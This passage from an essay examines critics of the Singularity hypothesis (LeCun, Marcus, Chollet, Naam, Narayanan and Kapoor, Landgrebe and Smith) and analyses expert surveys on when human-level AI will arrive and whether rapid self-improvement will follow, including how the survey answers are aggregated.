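Some critics who seem to dispute only the date of the Singularity have not accepted that it will happen. An AI researcher writing for Scroll.in complains that supporters treat it as a logical certainty and ask only when it will come. He has "considerable doubt about its inevitability" and says many of his colleagues do too.

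### Critics of the technical route

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to found his own company, has often said that machines will eventually surpass people. He doubts that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text, can do so. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared the roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text such a model is trained on with what a child takes in by sight. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, fifty times as much as the model. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from seeing the world and acting in it. He wants to build "world models" that learn to predict what will happen in an environment.

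The byte count is a crude measure, because each moment of vision mostly repeats the last, and children born blind still grow up intelligent. LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate. If each word has a 1 percent chance of taking an answer off course, a 100-word answer has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of staying on course, and a 1,000-word answer has almost none. But this calculation holds only if the errors are independent and the system can't correct them. Newer systems often check and revise their work.

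LeCun told Fridman that human-level AI would arrive through gradual progress and would not be a single event. He therefore accepts that machines will match and surpass people, but rejects the sudden takeoff.

Gary Marcus, the psychologist on IEEE Spectrum's 2017 panel, has long argued that neural networks handle cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he proposed combining them with explicit symbols, stored knowledge and models of how the world works. His 2017 estimate of 20 to 50 years shows that he was rejecting a method and an early date. His public wagers also concern early dates. In late 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that runs only to the end of 2027 and so doesn't show what he expects by 2050. Marcus bet that AI systems would not be able to do eight of ten demanding tasks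 by the 2027 deadline, including making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agrees with much of this diagnosis but still expects superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains) by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). He has argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He disagrees with Marcus mainly about how long the missing abilities will take to build.

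### Critics of the explosion

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for building neural networks, is the clearest example of a critic who accepts that superhuman machines will be built but denies that an intelligence explosion will follow. His website summarises his 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" as arguing that the idea rests on a misunderstanding of both intelligence and self-improving systems. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes most of the essay's argument. In the quoted passages, Chollet says that civilisation as a whole "will create superhuman AI", over centuries, but that those machines will not be able to develop AI greater than themselves, any more than a single person can.

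Chollet first argues that intelligence is always specialised and depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so nobody can increase it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He adds that people with extraordinary IQs do not take over the world.

Yudkowsky replied that the real world is far more orderly than a random selection from all possible problems. He used Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for predicting coin flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

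(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule puts the chance of heads at 151/227, or about two thirds. It learns almost any bias from experience and loses very little if the coin is fair. A method can therefore be general enough for the real world, even though it has no advantage over all imaginable worlds. Yudkowsky thought that geniuses reveal little about the limits of intelligence, because all human brains share nearly the same design. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, passed the best human players within three days. But Go is a favourable example, because a program can play huge numbers of games quickly and at little expense, and the winner is always clear, whereas much scientific research depends on slow and expensive experiments.

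The second argument is that bottlenecks limit self-improvement. In an interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, Chollet says that recursive self-improvement is real but usually doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He imagines a device whose engine pushes harder the faster it accelerates. Air friction would still limit its speed. His main example is science, which produces technology that helps scientists work faster. The number of scientists has also grown exponentially, yet he thinks progress has been roughly linear. He cites work by the physicist Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of past discoveries, and the ratings stayed flat over time. Chollet calls his conclusion an intuition, not a mathematical proof.

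Chollet's comparison with science leaves open whether AI research would speed up. Suppose each advance takes ten times as much work as the one before. If the available research labour also grows tenfold between advances, they arrive at a steady pace, which is the pattern he sees in science. In AI research, however, the new machines can do some of the research themselves. If each advance multiplies the available labour by twenty, the next takes half as long, but if it multiplies the labour by only five, the next takes twice as long. The history of human science doesn't show which case applies, because no discovery has ever enlarged the supply of scientists in this way.

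Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blamed human institutions for this. He also accepted that bottlenecks are real. He suggested that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but still used ordinary computers, progress might speed up only fiftyfold. That would still be very fast, so the two men disagree mostly about how much bottlenecks would slow progress.

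Chollet has since cofounded Ndea, an AI company, and ARC Prize. The notes for his interview on the podcast Lightcone (2026) include a segment called "AGI by 2030?", and he suggests there that true general intelligence may require a fundamentally different approach. The date in that title is much sooner than the centuries in his 2017 essay, but an earlier date for human-level machines would not contradict his argument about what happens after they arrive.

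Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, put similar doubts into numbers. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor about 40 percent more intelligent than itself. The next improvement would be 19 percent, and each later one would be smaller still. The total gain is

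2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2,

so the AI's intelligence doubles once and then levels off. The ceiling depends on an assumption that every generation starts its design from scratch and has the same amount of time. If each one builds on its predecessor's work instead, the same square law lets intelligence keep growing at a constant rate. Neither version gives a takeoff, for which the difficulty would have to grow roughly in proportion to intelligence, or more slowly.

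In September 2026 Naam returned to the question with current data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but estimates that this feedback loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing so too. Noah Smith, who published the post on his blog, called himself agnostic about the explosion but expected the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without one.

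A critic can also take a middle position on speed, denying a literal singularity in the growth curve but still expecting progress much faster than anything people have seen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes growth that heads towards infinity at a fixed date from growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite. The first kind requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero, which can't happen if training and testing a new system always takes at least a few weeks.

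In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from getting people and organisations to adopt them. They expect AI's full effects to take decades. Factory owners took about that long to benefit from electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and working practices. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept. They predicted, for example, that machines would not forecast world events much better than trained people do, since much of the remaining error is chance.

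The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that many professionals were already using chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganise. A more direct problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that an intelligence explosion could begin with a single adopter, the company that builds the AI. Slow adoption by hospitals and courts would delay the benefits to patients and litigants but would not slow automated research inside that company. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need a separate argument about bottlenecks in research, such as Chollet's. They do not clearly grant the first event either, because they do not think that reaching human-level AI would change much by itself.

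### Critics who deny human-level machines

The philosopher John Searle was with Joy when he met Kurzweil in the hotel bar. By Joy's account, Searle insisted that people could not become robots or merge with them, because robots could not be conscious. This objection is compatible with an unconscious machine that outthinks everybody, so it does not rule out any of the four events.

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith deny the first event. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system. The parts of such a system interact differently as its surroundings change, and it never settles into a pattern that equations can capture. They hold that people therefore can't model it mathematically well enough for a computer to reproduce its behaviour. Because a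 computer can only run such a model, they conclude that human-level machine intelligence is impossible. They accept that machines can beat people at narrow tasks.

The main reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that engineers don't have to model the brain to match what it does. Aeroplanes fly without any model of a bird's muscles, and evolution produced human intelligence without a model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would never master human conversation. Chatbots have since made that claim much harder to defend, although fluent conversation is only part of human ability.

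In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue from the theory of computation instead. They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. From these she has to find a program of limited size that behaves like a person noticeably more often than chance. Assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists accept, the paper proves that no efficient method can do this in general. As the situations grow more complex, the time required soon exceeds any practical limit. Van Rooij and colleagues still think that human thought may be a form of computation, so they allow that a human-level machine could exist in principle. But they deny that anybody can find one in practice by learning from data, and they call the systems that companies sell "decoys".

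Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, answered in 2024 that their proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof covers arbitrary pairings of situations and behaviour, including ones with no pattern to learn. Human behaviour is highly structured, and a particular learning system may be well suited to that structure. Yudkowsky replied similarly to Chollet that a problem can be hopeless in general but manageable in the real world. Guerzhoy's objection means that the theorem alone can't rule out successful learning, though it doesn't show that learning will succeed.

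Landgrebe and Smith, and van Rooij and colleagues, have published their reasons for rejecting the first event. Even if both arguments fail, supporters can't count these critics as silently accepting it.

### Where the critics stand

In the table below, "expected" means that a critic says an event will happen, and "possible" means that the critic says only that it could. "Doubted" means that the critic thinks it unlikely, at least in the near future. "Open" means that the critic declines to commit or doesn't address the point. The marks are based on the statements above, which date from 2008 for Hofstadter and Aaronson.

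| Critic | Machines match people | Machines surpass people | Very fast self-improvement | Change beyond prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | possible by 2030 | possible | open | possible |
| Hofstadter | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Allen and Greaves | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Aaronson | possible | possible | open | doubted |
| LeCun | expected | expected | doubted | open |
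| Marcus | expected | open | open | open |
| Chollet | expected | expected | denied | open |
| Naam | open | open | doubted | doubted |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | open | doubted | doubted | doubted |
| Landgrebe and Smith | denied | denied | denied | open |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | denied in practice | denied in practice | open | open |

Critics in only two of the eleven rows deny that machines could match people, which somewhat favors the supporters' view. But nobody in the table expects very fast self-improvement, and critics in five rows doubt or deny it. These critics disagree with Good and Vinge about what will happen, as well as when. The table includes critics because their objections differ, so the counts can't show how common each view is.

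### Three ways to overcount concessions

Reading "might" as "will" would add many more concessions to this table, but a person can honestly say "might" about something with a 10 percent chance. Allen and Greaves supposed that a singularity might one day occur. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* introduced their article by saying that the debate was about when the Singularity will happen, which turns a possibility into a certainty.

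*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that automating AI research "could trigger" an intelligence explosion. The warning is a reason to prepare for an explosion, but it doesn't show how probable any of them thinks one is.

Critics' silence can also be mistaken for agreement. Joy complained that many people who knew about the dangers were "strangely silent", or told him when pressed that his worries were old news. He wrote that he did not know where they hid their fear, which assumes that they were afraid. People can also keep quiet because they find the danger remote or the whole scenario absurd. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson explains that he left the subject alone because he thought there was little worth saying about it and other people were already saying it well. Pinker did not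 deny in 2008 that machines could match people, but reading that as agreement ignores his "Never, ever" about the Singularity.

The last mistake is to quote a hypothetical as a belief. Joy's article includes a long passage in which Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, first asks readers to "postulate" that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. The next sentence describes machines doing all the work. Starting the quotation there and cutting that sentence's opening words would turn an assumption into a forecast. Similarly, Aaronson wrote that he would "salute our new overlords" only if machines demanded their rights with originality, humour and wit, and then quickly made people obsolete, which in 2008 he thought was probably centuries away.

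Narayanan and Kapoor are also easy to misquote in this way. In late 2025 they published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads rapidly to superintelligence. Both sides agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it in the near future. Quoting this without the "if" would make it sound as though Narayanan and Kapoor had abandoned their thesis that AI is a normal technology.

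## Surveys on whether and when machines will match people

Researchers who run surveys can avoid some of these misreadings by giving everyone the same definition and asking for a probability or a year, so nobody has to guess how likely a respondent meant by "might." Since 1972, they have been asking AI specialists when machines will match people, and some have included "never" among the possible answers.

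### The polls before 2012

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, collected several older polls before reporting their own. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build computers with "intelligence at adult human level". The figures were 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. Müller and Bostrom print these as percentages, but they add up to only 62. They may be numbers of people, which would fit a poll of 67. The published categories include no separate one for people who thought it would never happen.

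AI@50 was a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, fifty years after the workshop there that launched the field. Participants voted on when machines would first be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence", and they could answer "never". Of the 123 who voted, 50 said never, 50 said in more than fifty years, and 23 chose an earlier date.

So 41 percent of a well-informed audience denied that the event would ever happen, which is strong evidence against the claim that everybody accepts it. The wording accounts for some of the denial, since "every other aspect" might include emotion or consciousness. Participants also voted that day on whether people would ever understand the brain well enough to simulate human thought by machine. Only 21 percent said never when asked about the brain's basic operations, and 14 percent when asked about its architecture. Some participants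 apparently believed that people would learn enough to simulate thought but that machines would still lack some part of intelligence.

A single vote also doesn't show how sure the voter was. Someone who gave such machines a 30 percent chance of ever existing would probably have voted "never", as would someone who thought them impossible.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent out a questionnaire about when to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They used this new term in the questions instead of "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" because they thought respondents would associate those words with particular camps. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent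 probability of HLMI, assuming that science continues without major disruption, and could answer "never" for any of the three.

The questionnaire went to four groups with different leanings. The first group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of AI, had been a keynote speaker. They were mostly theorists, and many were critical of claims that progress would be easy. The second group had participated in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence and were committed to building it. The other two groups were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most cited living authors in the field.

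| Group | Respondents | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Artificial general intelligence | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Answered "never" | | 2 people (1.2%) | 7 people (4.1%) | 28 people (16.5%) |

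The often-quoted overall median of 2040 for a 50 percent chance was heavily influenced by respondents from the artificial general intelligence conferences, who made up 42 percent of the sample. The other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), which used the same definition with a larger sample, points out that people who work on general intelligence might be predisposed to expect it early. But the difference is only eight to ten years, and the theorists who were often critical of the field did not expect it later than the most cited authors did.

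The mean year for a 50 percent chance was 2081, four decades after the median. Answers could range from 2012 to 5000, and a few very late ones raise the mean considerably.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of both averages. This hardly affects the 50 percent year, for which only seven people answered "never," but it matters more for the 90 percent year, for which 28 did. If the other 142 people all gave a year, the published median of 2075 is the middle of their answers. Counting the 28 "never" answers as later than any date would move the median to about 60 percent of the way through those 142 answers, making it later than 2075.

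These three shares of "never" answers mean different things. A person who answers "never" for 90 percent doubts that HLMI will ever be that likely, but may still think it more likely than not. A person who answers "never" for 50 percent does not expect HLMI to become more likely than not at any date. Only a "never" for 10 percent comes close to a prediction that HLMI won't happen, and two out of 170 people gave that answer.

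When the same questionnaire asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 17.8 percent of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Nearly all of them must still have accepted that the probability of HLMI would reach 10 percent one day, since only two people ticked "never" at the 10 percent level. Perhaps they meant that no single method would be enough, or perhaps they ticked the box carelessly. Quoting the 17.8 percent as the share of experts who think HLMI impossible would overstate that share by a factor of about fifteen.

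### The ESPAI series

AI Impacts has run the longest series of these surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences to take part. Its definition of HLMI is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. A machine that did most jobs as well as a typical worker, at twice the cost, would count as HLMI for Müller and Bostrom but not for AI Impacts.

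*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, and the peer-reviewed paper *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the next two. AI Impacts collected the answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The fourth-round figures below come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

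| Answers collected | Respondents | Where they had published | Definition of HLMI | Year of 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | NIPS and ICML | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML | The same | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Those two and four more venues | The same | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | The same six venues | The same | 2042 | 18 |

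The peer-reviewed paper gives 2060 rather than 2059 for the 2022 survey, probably because of rounding, so it reports a thirteen-year shift between 2022 and 2023. Only 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 gave the HLMI forecasts behind the published date, because AI Impacts assigned many questions at random to keep the survey short.

The predicted date for human-level AI barely changed from 2016 to 2022, then moved 17 years earlier over the next two survey rounds. ChatGPT launched and AI progressed rapidly for a year between those rounds. Müller and Bostrom had worried that predictions cluster around 25 years ahead no matter when people are asked, but in that case the date would have moved about a year later every year.

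The 2023 round covered more venues than the one before, so the jump might have come from a change in who answered. But Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. They also tested the change among respondents who had answered in the same question format and found it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

But each round recruits mostly new authors, so the series doesn't show how individuals changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that also questioned people who had answered in 2016. Its new respondents put the 50 percent year at 2060, on a similar but slightly looser definition, which is close to the 2058 that the paper gives for 2016. Among the returning respondents, however, the date moved back fourteen years, from 2062 to 2076. People willing to answer such a survey twice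 may be unusual, but the result is a good reason not to read the ESPAI table as a record of researchers being steadily won over.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly, by asking how far respondents' own areas had progressed towards human-level performance since the respondents started working in them. If someone has worked on speech for ten years and thinks the field has covered a third of the distance, it would need another twenty years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years from the direct question in 2023. This method assumes a constant pace, but 60 percent of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers. It also treats each area separately, and the last area to reach human level could take far longer than the median one.

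### How many answers become one date

AI Impacts took the years 2047 and 2042 from an aggregate forecast, a single probability curve made from all respondents' answers. It could publish those years even if no respondent predicted either one.

Each respondent supplies three points. Half of them receive fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years from now, and give a probability for each. The others receive fixed probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent and give a number of years for each. The researchers then proceed as follows:

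1. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve is a cumulative gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and climbs towards 100 percent. Two adjustable numbers control its shape and how far it stretches over time.
2. For every future year, they take the mean of the probabilities on all these curves. With n respondents whose curves are F₁(t) to Fₙ(t), the aggregate is F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.
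3. They read off the year in which the aggregate reaches 50 percent.

Take two invented respondents, Anna and Ben. For 10, 20 and 50 years from now, Anna gives probabilities of 50, 75 and 97 percent, and Ben gives 8, 16 and 35 percent. The simplest kind of gamma curve fits both of them almost exactly:

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/h),

where h is the number of years until the person's probability reaches 50 percent. For Anna h is 10, and for Ben it is 80. Averaging the two curves gives these values.

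| Years from now | Anna | Ben | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 8% | 29% |
| 20 | 75% | 16% | 45% |
| 24 | 81% | 19% | 50% |
| 50 | 97% | 35% | 66% |
| 80 | almost 100% | 50% | 75% |

The aggregate reaches 50 percent after about 24 years, by which time Anna thinks the machines are very likely to exist and Ben thinks they are unlikely to. Their own 50 percent dates, 10 and 80 years away, average 45 years, almost twice as long as the aggregate's. Anna has more influence on the result because her probability rises quickly in the early years while Ben's barely changes.

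Such a date is therefore not the typical expert's opinion, although people often describe it that way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls 2047 "a median estimate" of the researchers surveyed in 2023, but 2047 is the year when the mean of their curves crosses 50 percent, which can be many years from the median respondent's own date. Müller and Bostrom's 2040 is a median of individual answers. That difference alone makes it hard to compare with ESPAI's 2061, and the surveys also used different definitions, so the two figures don't show that experts came to expect HLMI 21 years later between 2012 and 2016.

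The published graphs also show a shaded band around the aggregate, and the band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues explain that the larger sample gave them a better estimate of the average, though respondents did not agree with each other any more than before.

### The reanalysis of the 2023 data

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, questioned the choices made in processing the 2023 answers. Both fitting a curve to three points and combining the curves require judgement, and different reasonable choices give different dates. AI Impacts published the work on its site and announced it in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which introduced open-source code that lets others try their own choices.

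Tom Adamczewski made two main changes to the analysis. He pooled the HLMI answers with those about the full automation of labor (FAOL), for which respondents had given much later dates, and he reported the median respondent's view instead of averaging everyone's probabilities. On this analysis, the median expert gave full automation a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The median expert's estimate reaches 50 percent somewhere between those years, whereas the original HLMI aggregate reached it in 2047.

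A third invented respondent, Clara, shows why the median can give a later date than the mean. Suppose her probability takes 200 years to reach 50 percent. The mean of the three curves now crosses 50 percent after about 52 years. Ben's probability is always in the middle, so the median curve is his, which crosses 50 percent after 80 years. The order reverses at 90 percent, which Ben's curve reaches after about 266 years and the mean after about 384, because Clara's probability rises so slowly. Averaging the curves of people who disagree produces one that rises early and levels off late, and it may not resemble any of theirs.

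Adamczewski also showed how strongly the experts disagreed. A quarter of them put the probability of full automation by 2048 at 1 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 60 percent or more. He advised against reducing their answers to a single date and preferred ranges of probability.

A forum post about the reanalysis is titled *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. The title is fair to the pooled median, but some of the extra length comes from adding the FAOL answers, so readers who care only about HLMI have less reason to revise the date. The reanalysis also does not cover the answers from late 2024, which moved the ordinary aggregate another five years earlier. The wide spread of answers is more informative than either date about whether critics accept the first event. A quarter of these researchers practically rule out full automation by the 2040s, when Kurzweil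 expects the Singularity, yet the median expert still thinks it 80 percent likely by 2103.

### LEAP's demanding definition

The most recent large set of dates comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same experts repeatedly. It also includes superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026.

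Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a commercially available system that does all of the following:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance.
- It does so in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, across all sectors.
- Within each occupation, it does so on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
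- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

To meet LEAP's standard, a system has to beat all but the best tenth of lawyers, accountants, translators and everyone else who works mainly with information. It would fail if it could do only 85 percent of the tasks in even one occupation, or if it cost $600 to do $100 worth of legal work. Müller and Bostrom asked only for a typical human's performance in most professions, so a machine could easily meet their definition decades before it met LEAP's.

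The median expert put the probability at 80 percent. Assuming it does happen, the experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80 percent, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional, so a person who held all the experts' median views would give AGI a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), not 50 percent. The chance would be 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065. If it rose steadily between 2050 and 2065, it would reach 50 percent in the late 2050s. This conversion is rough because the experts who gave middling answers to one question may not have done so on the other.

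The remaining 20 percent is the probability that the median expert assigns to all other outcomes, not the share of experts who reject the event. Those outcomes include AGI arriving after 2100, a system that does the work but costs too much, and panelists failing to agree that a system qualifies. People have argued for years over whether programs passed the Turing test, and a panel could argue over "every occupation" for just as long.

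LEAP's date is later than ESPAI's 2042, though its target is in some ways easier. ESPAI's target, HLMI, covers every task, including physical ones such as surgery or installing the wiring in a house, and the machines have to work more cheaply than people. LEAP leaves out physical work and allows costs up to five times as high. But LEAP requires a product on the market that a majority recognises, while HLMI only has to be feasible. ESPAI's respondents also answered more than a year before LEAP's, so newer progress can't explain their earlier date. Differences between the two groups of experts and in how the researchers combined the answers probably matter more than the definitions.

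### Doubts about the route

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) included a survey in its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. According to a summary by van der Weij, 475 people responded, of whom 67 percent were academics and 19 percent worked for companies. Seventy-six percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This is sometimes taken as evidence that researchers don't expect human-level machines at all, but the question was only about current approaches. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that over 60 percent thought a system approaching human-like reasoning would need symbolic methods, which is close to what Gary Marcus has long argued.

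These answers concern one way of reaching AGI. Imagine a researcher who gives the scaling of current methods a 10 percent chance of producing AGI by 2060. She also thinks that if scaling fails, there is a 60 percent chance that somebody will find a better method in time. Her overall probability is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64.

She belongs with the 76 percent but still thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2060. LeCun is a real example. He rejects large language models as a route to AGI but expects machines to surpass people.

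Many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents must have held a similar combination of views. From a list of approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, 32.5 percent chose methods that were "currently completely unknown", and only 39.6 percent chose artificial neural networks, the approach that has since produced nearly all the progress. Yet the same respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a more recent Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, in which 52.4 percent thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough but only 3.9 percent thought it can't be achieved.

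Still, doubts about how machines will come to match people are a good reason to predict a later or less certain date. Engineers can roughly estimate how much computing power they will have in five years, but nobody can predict when researchers will find an idea they don't yet have. If the 76 percent are right, forecasts that extend the present trend lose much of their support.

The phrase "current AI approaches" has also become less clear. Developers now train models to reason through long problems and give them tools, memory and the ability to check their own work. One respondent might call this more scaling, while another might call it the new approach she thought was needed. If these methods led to AGI, the two could disagree about whether the majority had been wrong.

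### How many say never

The ESPAI aggregate can't show what share of respondents reject HLMI, because every gamma curve eventually climbs towards 100 percent. If someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that HLMI will ever exist, the right curve would level off at 30 percent, but the fitting procedure can only use one that keeps rising very slowly. If Dora, who is certain that HLMI is impossible, replaces Clara, one of the three curves stays at zero. The mean of the three then takes about 81 years to reach 50 percent, compared with 24 for Anna and Ben alone, and it can never exceed 67 percent.

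For a count of outright rejection, that leaves the polls that offered it as an answer.

| Poll | What respondents rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Machines will ever simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% of 123 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | The probability of HLMI will ever reach 10% | 1.2% of 170 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | The probability of HLMI will ever reach 50% | 4.1% of 170 |
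| Cybernews, 2026 | AGI can be achieved | 3.9% of 103 |

The AI@50 voters chose between dates and "never", so the fairest comparison is with the 4.1 percent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents who answered "never" at the 50 percent level. The tenfold difference that remains is too large to explain by six years of progress, most of which came before neural networks' first great successes in image recognition. The AI@50 question covered every aspect of intelligence, whereas Müller and Bostrom's covered competent work in most professions. Many specialists seem to accept that a machine could do people's jobs but not that one could have a complete human mind.

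The second event, that machines surpass people, may be more disputed. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then directed the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of AAAI when they expected superintelligence, and a quarter of those who replied said never. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* notes that his respondents included Geoffrey Hinton and Rodney Brooks. He asked them to choose among broad periods rather than give probabilities, so some who said never may only have thought superintelligence unlikely.

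None of these researchers reported separately on people who reject the Singularity, but Müller and Bostrom's figures limit how many critics could have denied the first event. The 43 respondents from the philosophy and theory conference were the group most inclined to doubt grand claims about AI. Even if both people who ticked "never" at the 10 percent level came from that group, the other 41 accepted that HLMI would one day have at least a 10 percent chance. If all seven who ticked "never" at the 50 percent level came from it too, 36 of the 43 still expected the chance to reach 50 percent. This is the best survey evidence for the supporters' claim about critics, though it covers only the people who chose to reply. The 10 percent level is also a weak test of agreement, since someone who gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by the year 3000 would be counted among the 41.

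## Surveys and interviews on rapid self-improvement

Experts agree much less about how fast machines would improve after matching people than about whether they will match people at all. Almost all of Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected the chance of human-level machines to reach at least 50 percent eventually, but most gave superintelligence only a small chance of following within two years. In the 2023 ESPAI round, 47 percent of those who judged the argument for an intelligence explosion thought it unlikely to be right. However, most of the people asked in both surveys expected machines to far surpass people within thirty years of matching them, so they disagree with Good and Vinge mainly about speed.

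### Two years or thirty

Müller and Bostrom asked their 170 respondents to assume that HLMI, a machine that does most jobs at least as well as a typical person, will exist at some point. Respondents then gave the probability that machines far better than every human in most professions would follow within two years and within thirty years.

| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
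| Philosophy and theory of AI (median) | 10% | 60% |
| Artificial general intelligence (median) | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association (median) | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most cited authors (median) | 5% | 50% |
| All (median) | 10% | 75% |
| All (mean) | 19% | 62% |

As with the 2040 date for HLMI, participants from the artificial general intelligence conferences raise the overall median. Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. That is true of the whole sample, but the most cited researchers in the field put the chance at about 50%.

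Respondents had to imagine machines going from the level of a typical worker to far better than the best person in the world. Chess programs took thirty years to make a similar advance, from first beating a person in a tournament in 1967 to beating the world champion in a match in 1997. Someone who had this history in mind would give a low probability to such an advance within two years. But Good's argument is about machines that design their successors, which chess programs did not do.

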